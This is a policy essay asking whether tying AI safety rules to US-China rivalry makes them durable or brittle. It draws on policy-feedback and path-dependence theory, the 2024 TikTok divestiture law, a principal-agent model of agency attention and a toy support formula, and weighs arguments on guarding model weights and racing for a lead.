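# Does tying AI safety to great-power rivalry make safety policy durable or brittle?

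## What the question means and how to tell whether a safety rule has lasted

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety policy consists of the rules, tests and reporting duties that governments use to try to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Some advocates in the United States argue that safety measures help the country compete with China, for instance because foreign customers will prefer systems that have passed tests, or because well-guarded laboratories lose fewer secrets. That argument can persuade politicians who are reluctant to regulate, but it is unclear what happens to the measures when the competition changes.

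Suppose Congress required AI developers to test each new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the deciding votes came from members who thought the test would give American products an advantage. A few years later, a Chinese developer catches up, and the months spent testing start to seem like lost time. The government might keep the test anyway, give the testers another job, such as measuring how good the Chinese models are, or drop the test. Better relations with China could endanger the rule just as much, since members who cared only about China would then have no reason to defend it.

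A *safety measure* is a rule, test, duty or device meant to prevent accidental or deliberate harm from a technology. Its *safety content* is what it does to reduce harm, apart from its name, budget or legal existence. A *rivalry justification* is the argument that a measure deserves support because it helps a country compete with another great power. A measure is *durable* if its safety content survives changes in government, in the threat and in relations with the rival. It is *brittle* if any such change destroys that content, even if the measure still formally exists.

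### Safety, security and staying ahead

In English, *safety* work guards against accidents and faults, such as engine failure, while *security* work guards against adversaries, such as hijackers or spies, who will look for a way around any defence. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, so a Chinese official who calls for AI *ānquán* may mean either. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy objected to Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It argued that a government that looks only for misuse is like someone who worries about who the pilot is and ignores the condition of the plane. That seems right for AI that runs a power grid, which can fail without an attacker. Still, a lot of practical work serves both purposes, just as a lock on a laboratory freezer stops both thieves and careless students.

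The reasons people give for a measure also need separating. Advocates can argue that it protects the public, protects the nation from attack, or keeps the country ahead of a rival, and politicians often fail to distinguish these reasons. Sometimes one rule serves all three. For example, AI companies could be required to guard their models' weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A criminal could use a stolen model to defraud people, a hostile army could use it for cyberattacks, and a Chinese company could use it to skip a year of research.

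But when circumstances change, one reason can stop applying while another still does. Once Chinese companies have models just as good, the argument about staying ahead no longer holds, but the fraudsters are as much of a problem as before. When a safety measure is slow, the reasons conflict from the start. Someone who wants to protect the public may accept three months of testing to find a dangerous fault, which someone who wants to win a race will count as a loss.

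Political scientists call it *securitization* when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The concept comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in a 1998 book. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes how it works. Someone with authority names a thing that must survive (usually the nation), describes an urgent danger to it, and asks an audience to accept steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy. The issue counts as securitized only when the audience is persuaded, whether or not the danger is real.

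Securitization and rivalry often go together, but either can occur alone. A scientist who warns that AI could destroy humanity is securitizing it without naming a rival, and the natural remedy is cooperation with China. A trade official who wants American AI to outsell Chinese AI is treating China as a rival but need not claim that anyone's survival is at stake.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press. They distinguish talk of *threats*, which identifies an enemy and calls for extraordinary action, from talk of *risks*, which describes diffuse future harms that regulators can manage by precaution. They conclude that managing risks supports more sustainable policy than hunting for threats. If they are right, rivalry would be a poor basis for safety rules. However, they studied how people talk about AI and did not track which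 policies lasted, so their conclusion is better read as a hypothesis about durability than as a finding.

### What it means for a measure to last

A law can stay in force for decades and have no effect. *The Quest for Durability* (Jordan and Moore, 2020), which examines European climate policy, therefore separates three dimensions of durability. The *instrument* is the specific means, such as a tax or a regulation, and it is not durable if a government quickly rewrites or dismantles it. Scholars often require an instrument to outlast at least one election cycle, though they have not agreed on a minimum. The *goals* are what the policy aims to achieve and how strict those aims are. The *outcomes* are the policy's actual effects, compared with what its designers expected.

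Legal survival concerns only the instrument. We also have to look at goals and outcomes to tell whether the safety content has survived, which gives four possible results for the imaginary weapons test.

| Result | Instrument | Safety content | The AI test some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | In force | Intact | Developers still run the test and hold back models that fail |
| Kept in name only | In force on paper | Mostly lost | Nobody enforces the test, or it misses what newer models can do |
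| Redirected | In force, with a new goal | Displaced by another purpose | The testers spend their time comparing American and Chinese models |
| Ended | Repealed or expired | Gone, unless something else supplies it | Developers release models untested, or test only if they wish |

Real cases can fit two rows, and part of a measure may survive while another part is dropped. "Kept" is not always the good result. Jordan and Moore point out that some very durable farming and transport policies have locked in pollution. A test should also end if the danger it checks for turns out not to exist.

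### A worked example: the TikTok law

The 2024 American law on TikTok is a recent, well-documented example of a law whose supporters relied heavily on rivalry with China to argue for it, though it is not an AI safety rule. TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million users in the United States. Until January 2026 it belonged wholly to ByteDance, a Beijing company that Chinese law requires to assist state intelligence work. American officials feared that the Chinese government could collect users' data or secretly change what they saw. President Trump tried to restrict the app by executive order in 2020, but federal courts blocked the restrictions. The Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards in 2021 and 2022, and judged the company's offer inadequate.

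Congress responded with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. According to The Daily Signal's *TikTok Bill Passes in House With Bipartisan Support*, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave three justifications for the bill in two sentences, calling China "America's largest geopolitical foe", accusing it of harvesting Americans' data, and warning of harmful content reaching young people.

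The House passed the TikTok bill on its own on 13 March 2024, by 352 votes to 65. In April it folded the bill into a larger package (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *TikTok on the Clock*, 2024), and Congress enacted it as part of a supplemental appropriations act (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2024). The Senate vote of 79 to 18 is weaker evidence of support for the bill than it looks, because senators were voting on much more than TikTok. President Biden signed the package on 24 April.

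The law made it illegal, from 19 January 2025, for American companies to distribute, update or host TikTok unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". That meant a sale after which no foreign adversary controlled the app and it had no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

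TikTok challenged the law as a breach of free speech and lost. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court relied only on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. It noted that no legislator appeared to have disputed that risk. By mid-January 2025, the law had large majorities in Congress, near-total agreement on the danger and the Supreme Court's approval.

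Nobody enforced the TikTok law, because on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General to hold off until 5 April. He later extended the delay to 19 June, 17 September and then 16 December. In September, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (Trump, 2025) declared that a proposed sale met the law's terms and barred enforcement for 120 days from 25 September, until 23 January 2026. *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* (2025), published in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, found no sign by June that Trump had made the certification the law required. Several Republican senators complained, but Congress did nothing.

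The Justice Department also wrote to companies such as Apple and Google to promise that they would face no claims. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, found a broader argument in the letters. The Attorney General read the law as leaving the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs untouched, so the president could set the law aside when a shutdown would interfere with those powers. The Attorney General was thus citing national security as a reason not to apply a law that Congress had passed on national security grounds.

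The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the law took effect. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) lists the main buyers as Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, which together own 45 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law presumes foreign control. It also licenses its algorithm to the new venture.

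The administration and critics of the deal disagree about whether that counts as the separation Congress demanded. The administration says that the venture now runs the algorithm and content moderation, that an American company stores the data, and that American security partners retrain and monitor the recommendation system. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an institute in Washington, wrote in FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that ByteDance still controls the source code and that the arrangement probably breaks the law. In a letter to the venture that May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) called the licence exactly the kind of relationship that Congress had tried to prohibit. He cited an official's earlier estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which Oracle thought would take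 three years to review. Markey had opposed the law as unworkable, so he is partly defending his earlier position.

Perhaps most tellingly, the safeguards largely follow "Project Texas", and the key difference is who owns the company (Fortune, 2026). Project Texas was ByteDance's own earlier proposal for domestic data storage, an independent board and code inspection, and it had failed to satisfy politicians before 2024.

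By the scheme above, the law was kept in name only throughout 2025. It was not amended and had no effect on who controlled the app, though the threat of enforcement presumably helped bring about a sale. Its status since January 2026 is harder to judge and depends on which justification one treats as the law's purpose. If the purpose was to keep data out of China, the new storage rules and the change of ownership may have achieved a good deal. If it was to end ByteDance's role in the algorithm, the licence leaves much of that undone. There is little public evidence on outcomes, and Markey complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards in four months.

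The government has nonetheless acted as if the danger had passed. A separate 2022 law had banned TikTok from federal devices. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban no longer covered the American version of the app, relying heavily for the facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. In August, White House budget director Vought told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) that they could use TikTok on government devices again.

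Broad support at passage does not guarantee enforcement. This case does not show that the rivalry justification caused the failure, because several other explanations also fit. TikTok was popular, and Trump said he wanted to save it. The deadline was tight, and the government did not contest in court that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible. The law left enforcement to the Attorney General alone, so one reluctant official was enough to stop it, and private challengers struggle to show that they have a right to sue. Two investors in TikTok's competitors did sue in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity* (2026). The government asked the court to dismiss the case for lateness and lack of standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). Money was also involved.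 Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed news that the deal's investors would pay the government about $10 billion.

Rivalry probably did matter in one respect. American and Chinese officials negotiated over the app's sale for months, whereas a rule against lead in paint doesn't usually become a subject of bargaining between governments.

### How much a few cases can support

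In the older cases, from nuclear power, nuclear weapons, pathogen research, encryption and telephone networks, it is also hard to tell which of many causes produced the outcome. It helps to ask the same questions of each: what justified the measure, who gained and lost from it, what happened to its safety content when the rivalry grew or eased, and what else could explain the result. But the cases are few, and choosing them by hand introduces bias. Jordan and Moore criticize earlier research for starting from successful policies and tracing them backwards, which misses the "non-cases", policies that governments adopted but that did not last. A list of famous safety measures has the same defect, because historians rarely study rules that lapsed quietly soon after they were adopted.

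Jordan and Moore follow earlier work in holding that a study of policy change should cover at least ten years. The nuclear and encryption cases easily meet that standard. The TikTok law is less than three years old, and most government measures on advanced AI are not much older, so any verdict on them is provisional. Even after enough time has passed, outcomes are hard to observe because nobody can count the accidents that a rule prevented. Often the best available evidence is indirect: whether inspectors still inspect, whether anyone has ever failed the test, and whether failure has consequences.

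## How policies gain or lose support after they are adopted

The TikTok law passed with large majorities, but few people stood to lose a job or an income if the government failed to enforce it. Political scientists who study why laws last look at who comes to depend on a law as well as who voted for it. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Political scientists now use the term *policy feedback* for all the ways an adopted policy changes the politics that later determine whether it lasts.

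### What a policy leaves behind

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on how policies gain or lose support after they are adopted, most of it about pensions and other social programs. Most obviously, a policy can build support by paying people. Congress paid pensions to Union veterans after the American Civil War, and once it had made the pensions more generous, the veterans organized to demand more. Governments can also strengthen a group without paying it directly. Swedish trade unions ran the country's unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Union membership grew quickly in countries with that arrangement and settled at a higher level than elsewhere.

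A new policy also needs people to run it, and their skills affect what the government can do next. When the Great Depression came, Sweden already had officials who organized public works, and it relied on those officials to create jobs. Britain had officials who paid unemployment benefit, so it was better placed to expand benefits than to start public works. Pierson considered this the least well established kind of feedback, partly because scholars disagreed about what makes a government capable.

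A policy can also last because people have made plans that depend on it. Since 1939, Social Security, the American public pension, has paid current pensioners out of current workers' contributions. A switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents' retirement and once for its own. Pierson argues that this helped to defeat Ronald Reagan's attempts to restructure the system, and that Margaret Thatcher could move Britain a long way towards private pensions because the British earnings-related scheme was still too new to pay full pensions.

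Finally, people learn from earlier policies what to expect of new ones. Once officials had used social insurance against one risk, they tended to use it against the next. But experience can also discredit a policy. Although the Civil War pensions built a powerful lobby, middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of political patronage and turned against similar programs. Their opposition held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

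The imaginary weapons test for new AI models could provide income for testing companies and lead the government to train examiners. Developers would hire staff and plan their releases around it, and the public might come to assume that any model on sale had passed. These effects would not depend on rivalry with China, so they could keep the test going after the original argument for it had lost force.

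It is harder to say whether such feedback would happen. Pierson complained that scholars could easily find examples of feedback but did not know how common it was. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) found much the same problem in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Researchers had mostly studied programs that succeeded in building support, so they knew much less about when feedback occurs than about what it can do.

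### Why pensions have more defenders than safety rules

Pensioners would notice if their monthly payments stopped, but people who avoid an accident because of a safety rule usually never find out. Suppose a rule spares 300 million people an average of one dollar of harm a year, and costs five companies 40 million dollars each. The rule is worth having, since it prevents 300 million dollars of harm for 200 million. But hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar, while each company has good reason to hire lobbyists.

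Regulation can even lead its opponents to organize. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American business lobbying, which covers the rules Congress passed in the early 1970s. Many of those rules applied across industries, so executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers found they had common interests. They founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce.

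Patashnik and Zelizer name the Clean Air Act and airline deregulation as exceptions. They argue that policies with thinly spread benefits survive either because institutions change in a way that favours the general interest or because some group of service providers earns enough from the policy to defend it. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and the loopholes returned after lobbyists went back to work.

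Companies that sell AI tests could help defend a rule that requires testing, because their income depends on the tests continuing. But their income may not depend much on whether the tests find anything, and they might even prefer an easy test that annoys nobody. Groups that earn money from a rule are therefore better at keeping it in law than at keeping its safety requirements strong.

### Path dependence and the urn

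*Path dependence* is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely and reversal harder. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, links it to *increasing returns*, meaning that each step along a path increases the benefits of staying on it compared with the alternatives.

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If it comes up red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. After a second red it is 3/4, and after a third it is 4/5. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads in a row from a fair coin.

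Early draws have far more influence than late ones. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black, another draw can only move the share from 80 percent to 80.2 or 79.2. So the mixture settles down, but nobody can predict where, and a second run will probably end somewhere else. Pierson adds that the result may be worse than an alternative that lost out early. A mediocre AI test could keep out a better one just because every developer had already built its procedures around it.

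In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) argues that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for path dependence. If two technologies both improve with use, but one starts ahead and also improves faster, everyone will choose that one whatever accidents happen early on. Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns. A town with a single building plot that builds a stadium there cannot then build a hospital, even if stadiums never become more attractive as people use them. Page thinks such constraints, on space, money or attention, explain many cases that scholars had attributed to increasing returns.

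Page also points out that order is irrelevant in Pólya's urn. Drawing two reds and a black leaves three red balls and two black, whichever came first. In politics, the order of events often seems to matter a great deal. Page also distinguishes the claim that history affects what happens next from the claim that it affects where things end up. How a safety rule began might strongly affect its first few years but not its long-run fate.

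*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Watching people use AI is the main way policymakers learn which harms matter. But wider use makes the industry larger and better able to block new rules, so policymakers may no longer have the power to act by the time they know what to do. An industry's influence depends on how many voters work in it or depend on it, where those voters live, how much money it has and how much the public sympathizes with it. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

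Callander's suggestions include setting up a dedicated AI agency early. This risks *capture*, in which a public measure is steered towards the aims of an interest it was meant to restrain or stay independent of. Policymakers could also regulate so that the richest companies are not also the largest employers, which would make a united lobby less likely.

This is a theoretical argument, and Callander doesn't measure how fast the industry's influence is growing. If the argument is roughly right, an early rule is very valuable even if legislators adopt it for reasons that later stop applying. But competition with China could also help the industry gain influence, because it lets companies present their commercial interests as the nation's.

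### Getting a law passed and keeping it alive

The bargains that get a law through Congress can weaken it afterwards. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen struggling cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread eligibility across 227 congressional districts without raising the total budget. No city received enough money to have much stake in the program, and the government merged it into another funding scheme a few years later.

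Scheffler (2024) finds "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended American health insurance. Congress and the courts have since repealed or scaled back several of its most important provisions, some of which never took effect. Justifying AI safety policy by rivalry may well involve a similar tradeoff, because it wins votes from people who don't otherwise want the policy and have no particular reason to defend it later.

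Patashnik and Zelizer describe other reasons why reforms fail to change politics. Benefits may arrive too late. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but originally planned to start regular pensions only in 1942, and its position was shaky until Congress decided to start them earlier and make them more generous. Medicare, by contrast, which provides health insurance for older Americans, was running within a year of its passage in 1965. Later Congresses are also more likely to amend laws that passed narrowly over heavy opposition.

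A reform may also depend on institutions that are too weak or that help only temporarily. After the Civil War, Congress relied on the army and the federal courts to protect the rights of Black Southerners. Many judges were unsympathetic, and many Northerners disliked using soldiers to enforce the law in peacetime. Once the troops left, Southern states took the vote from Black citizens through violence and new laws.

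A policy may also lose support because people see it as a response to a passing emergency, and this is the reason most relevant to rivalry. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave work to unemployed young people from 1933, but politicians treated it as temporary and saw no more need for it when the Second World War absorbed the same young people. Patashnik and Zelizer expected similar trouble for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash. If markets boomed, opponents could say the crisis was over.

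*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) has the best available numbers on survival. It followed every domestic program that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003, and counted programs that ended separately from programs that Congress restructured. According to Patashnik and Zelizer's summary, a spending program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. At that rate, roughly one program in ten ends within a decade (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), not counting those that Congress restructures.

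Berry and colleagues also found that Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end a program when its own partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the program. A change in party control is therefore a possible alternative explanation for almost any case in which a safety measure weakened. The study is limited as evidence about safety measures because it covers programs that spend money, which have recipients to defend them, and because a program that still exists may no longer do what its founders wanted.

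### Losing support, or losing effect

*Self-undermining feedback* is policy feedback that strengthens a policy's opponents or weakens its supporters. It can start when organized groups suffer unexpected losses, when politicians play on voters' fear of loss, or when a new alternative makes the existing policy look worse. Daugbjerg and Bazzan observe in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, their study of how an environmental regulation ended, that scholars have mainly used policy feedback to explain why policies continue.

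In 1988 Congress extended Medicare to cover prescription drugs, and Reagan agreed on condition that older people themselves paid for it. The richest were to pay up to 800 dollars extra. Opponents claimed, falsely, that everyone would pay the full 800, and support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who had most to gain. Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later. AI safety rules can lose support in the same way, because companies bear the costs at once and the public may never see the benefits.

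A policy can also stop working without being repealed. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) distinguishes three ways this can happen. One is *drift*, in which a policy loses its effect because circumstances change while its rules stay the same. A minimum wage that does not rise with prices buys less every year, and a fixed number of inspectors can check a smaller share of a growing industry. Opponents of a rule often like drift because blocking an update is easier than winning a repeal and attracts less attention. A test for the dangerous abilities of this year's AI models will drift quickly unless someone has the authority to update it.

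*Conversion* means redirecting an existing rule or agency to a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to break up business monopolies, and federal courts soon applied it to striking trade unions. *Layering* means adding new rules on top of old ones, which gradually changes what the whole does. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe how British governments altered the House of Lords step by step without abolishing it. The addition of life peers to the hereditary chamber in 1958 is an example of layering.

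Drift also has political effects. Galvin and Hacker traced it in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and found that the people it harmed responded, with existing groups adapting and new ones forming. Because the outdated policy was still in force, they usually had to work around it, often through other levels or branches of government. This suggests that an outdated safety rule may be worse than no rule if it blocks a better one, though it could also give reformers a useful starting point. The four cases don't show which is more common, because Galvin and Hacker chose cases where drift had occurred.

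### Agencies do what their overseers can see

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) offers a mathematical account of how safety work can suffer inside an organization even when nobody is hostile to it. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The best-known example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics fear will lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

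A simple version has two tasks, to which the worker gives amounts of attention t₁ and t₂. Only the total is tiring, so the effort costs C(t₁ + t₂). The employer sees an imperfect measure of each task and pays a fixed wage plus α₁ for each measured unit of task 1 and α₂ for each unit of task 2. On average, then, the worker gains

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from task 2 to task 1 leaves the cost unchanged and raises expected pay by α₁ − α₂. If α₁ is even slightly larger, the worker will spend all the time on task 1. (In practice the shift is usually less extreme, because extra hours on one task achieve less and less.)

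The employer could raise α₂ to match. But if the measure of task 2 is mostly noise, the worker's pay would then depend largely on luck, and a cautious worker would demand extra pay for the risk. If task 2 can't be measured, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

Government agencies rarely pay bonuses of this kind, but budgets, promotions and praise from Congress can have the same effect. Congress can count how many AI models an agency has evaluated or how many days each approval took, but not how many attacks it has prevented. When rivalry with China increases the reward for speed, the model predicts that the agency will move its best people away from slow investigations, even if everyone there cares about safety.

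Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This is one argument against having a single agency both promote and regulate a technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. They also find that employers should limit outside activities most strictly when the main job is hard to measure, which would suggest barring safety inspectors from helping with export promotion.

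Putting safety in a separate agency is not always right. The simple version of the model assumes that tasks only compete for attention. If two tasks draw on the same knowledge, as when the engineers who help to build AI systems are also the best at finding their faults, an agency that only does safety may be worse at it. A separate agency may also be small and easy to ignore. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research on racial discrimination that gives some support to independence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had success against job discrimination, while the housing department, which had less autonomy, failed to do much about segregated neighbourhoods. But that is a single comparison, and white voters may have resisted change more fiercely where they lived than at work.

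### A toy model of safety and rivalry

A simple formula, invented here for illustration, shows how rivalry might affect different measures. Let S be the support that a measure gets for its safety value, a the amount by which it helps the country compete, c the amount by which it slows the country down, and r the intensity of the rivalry. Then

support = S + r(a − c).

When rivalry (r) rises by one, support for a measure changes by a − c, so support grows if a is larger than c and shrinks if c is larger. Suppose a measure needs support of at least 3 to survive. The numbers below are made up.

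| Measure | S | a | c | No rivalry (r = 0) | Moderate (r = 1) | Intense (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights against theft | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Three-month test before release | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety label for exports | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Guarding the weights survives with or without rivalry. The three-month test is just as valuable for safety, but it survives only without rivalry. The export label looks secure while the rivalry lasts but fails when relations improve.

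The values of a and c can also change, so a vote to adopt a policy doesn't show that support will last. Legislators might adopt the three-month test because they believe it helps American companies (a = 3, c = 1). At r = 1, its support is 6. If a Chinese developer then catches up, the delay starts to look like a disadvantage (a = 1, c = 3) and the rivalry intensifies (r = 2), so support falls to 0.

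At that point, officials could shorten the test instead of abolishing it, and have the testers compare American models with Chinese ones. Suppose this halves the safety value but makes the test more useful for competition, so that S = 2, a = 2 and c = 1. At r = 2, the new version has support of 4, which is enough to survive where the original would not. Under the formula, officials who want to save the test therefore have a reason to remove some of its safety content.

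The formula is heavily simplified. It treats support as a single number, but one determined official can sometimes stop enforcement, as happened with TikTok. S can also change over time. It may be small at first because the people a rule protects are scattered and unaware, and it may grow if the rule creates testing companies, skilled examiners and public expectations. A measure could in principle gain early support from rivalry and later last without it.

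### What the cases can test

The theories and the formula together lead to several predictions, and it is fairly clear what would count against each of them.

- As rivalry grows, measures that help a country compete should gain money and enforcement, while measures that slow it down should lose them. A slow, expensive safety rule that became stricter during an arms race, with no accident or public campaign to explain it, would be evidence against this.
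- As rivalry eases, a measure should last longer if companies have already invested in complying with it, if an agency has built up expertise or if some group earns its living from it. A measure that had none of these should be in trouble, unless the public values its safety effects enough by themselves.
- Safety measures that get in the way of competition should lose their content through drift or conversion more often than legislators repeal them outright. Frequent open repeals would suggest that opponents feel little need to be discreet.
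- Agencies that also promote a technology should neglect the parts of safety that are hardest to measure, and should do better after a split. If the new agency performs no better, divided attention was probably not the main problem.
- Changes in a measure's strength should follow changes in the rivalry more closely than changes of party. If they mostly follow elections, rivalry matters less than either its advocates or its critics suppose.

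## The arguments for and against resting AI safety on rivalry with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee and the founder of an AI investment firm, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that the United States has to reach *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, well before China does, partly so that it has time to be careful on the way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treated AI as a national security matter on the scale of nuclear weapons. But they expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that could give one country control, and they want governments to use the threat of sabotage, much like nuclear deterrence, to stop anyone from racing ahead. Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety advocate, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang's company, Scale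 AI, had recently won a major defence contract.

### Reaching politicians who dislike regulation

Anton Leicht opposes this approach but explains its political appeal in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025). Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial product, but they may well want a strategic capability to be safe and reliable. Safety advocates who talk about national security can therefore ask for much the same tests and be heard by people who would otherwise refuse to listen.

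Security agencies also have powers that a new regulator would lack. Aschenbrenner mentions intensive vetting of employees, prison for people who leak secrets, physical protection for data centres and the National Security Agency's knowledge of foreign hacking. He cites a security expert's estimate that if Beijing made it a top priority above all others, China could probably steal a company's most advanced model even after the company rushed to improve its security. In *The Project*, another essay in the series, he argues that ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation might change every week. He predicted that the government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028.

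Security agencies have permanent staff, large budgets and contractors who lobby for larger ones, so safety work that had become part of their job would probably survive a change of president. But there is a particular danger that these agencies could move their AI experts from safety work to defeating adversaries, which is what the agencies exist to do.

### Guarding the weights, and from whom

Guarding model weights is the usual example of a measure that helps with both safety and competition. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner points out that someone who stole the weights could bypass all of the developer's other safeguards. He also expects that if China stole an advanced model, the United States and China would both rush and take risks that a country with a comfortable lead could avoid.

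Strict security slows research, so companies have a reason to avoid it. Suppose it slows a laboratory by 10 percent. A company that adopts it alone falls behind its American competitors. If they all adopt it, the country advances at 90 percent of its former pace and keeps its discoveries, which Aschenbrenner considers much better than advancing at full speed and losing everything to spies. Aschenbrenner has doubts about regulation, but this is a good argument for a binding rule.

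But the two aims call for different amounts of security. Aschenbrenner uses a scale from Google DeepMind, which at the time rated its own protection at level 0, the most basic. By his reading, about level 1.5 would stop well-funded terrorists and criminals, level 3 would stop North Korea, and level 4, which he wants, might stop the most capable states. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about terrorists and disloyal employees, and don't expect to keep out superpowers. That fits the rest of their strategy, because a country can hardly deter a rival's project by threatening sabotage if it doesn't know what the rival is building.

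If relations with China improved, a government could relax security from level 4 to level 2 and still stop most criminals. Level 4 security could also get in the way of other safety work. Aschenbrenner's plans include constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave the job. Under these conditions, a researcher who thought a model was dangerous would find it hard to warn anyone outside.

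Tests and safeguards against misuse similarly benefit both the country that requires them and people elsewhere. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that makes developers limit what their models can do in biology because it fears a biological attack on its own territory. Governments everywhere want to keep biological weapons away from private groups, so this national security argument for testing would survive even if the United States and China stopped being rivals.

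### A lead that someone has to spend

Aschenbrenner also argues that being ahead is itself a safety measure. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that developers might need to pause for about six months during very rapid progress to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't pause. He has little hope for a treaty, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't shape its rules.

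A large enough lead would leave time for safety work, but the government holding it still has to be willing to give some of it up. The officials in charge would have spent years hearing that a few months could decide a war. Aschenbrenner describes a situation in which safety measurements look ambiguous and three more months would help, but then a report arrives that China has stolen the model's weights. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would handle this well. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

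The American lead also might not last long enough to be used. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing how quickly China caught up. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times China's.

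Aschenbrenner could reply that poor security helps explain why China caught up. But Abiri also names channels that better security wouldn't close. Companies publish models openly, researchers change employers, and it is getting cheaper to match what someone else has already done. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how many months separate the two countries, which a gap in ranking scores doesn't measure.

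### Giving up rules for speed

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that governments should win the AI race first and regulate later, because speed does more for national security than oversight could. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and the benefits of arriving first outweigh the dangers of careless deployment. Abiri disputes all three, arguing for instance that clear rules can attract investment by making liability more predictable.

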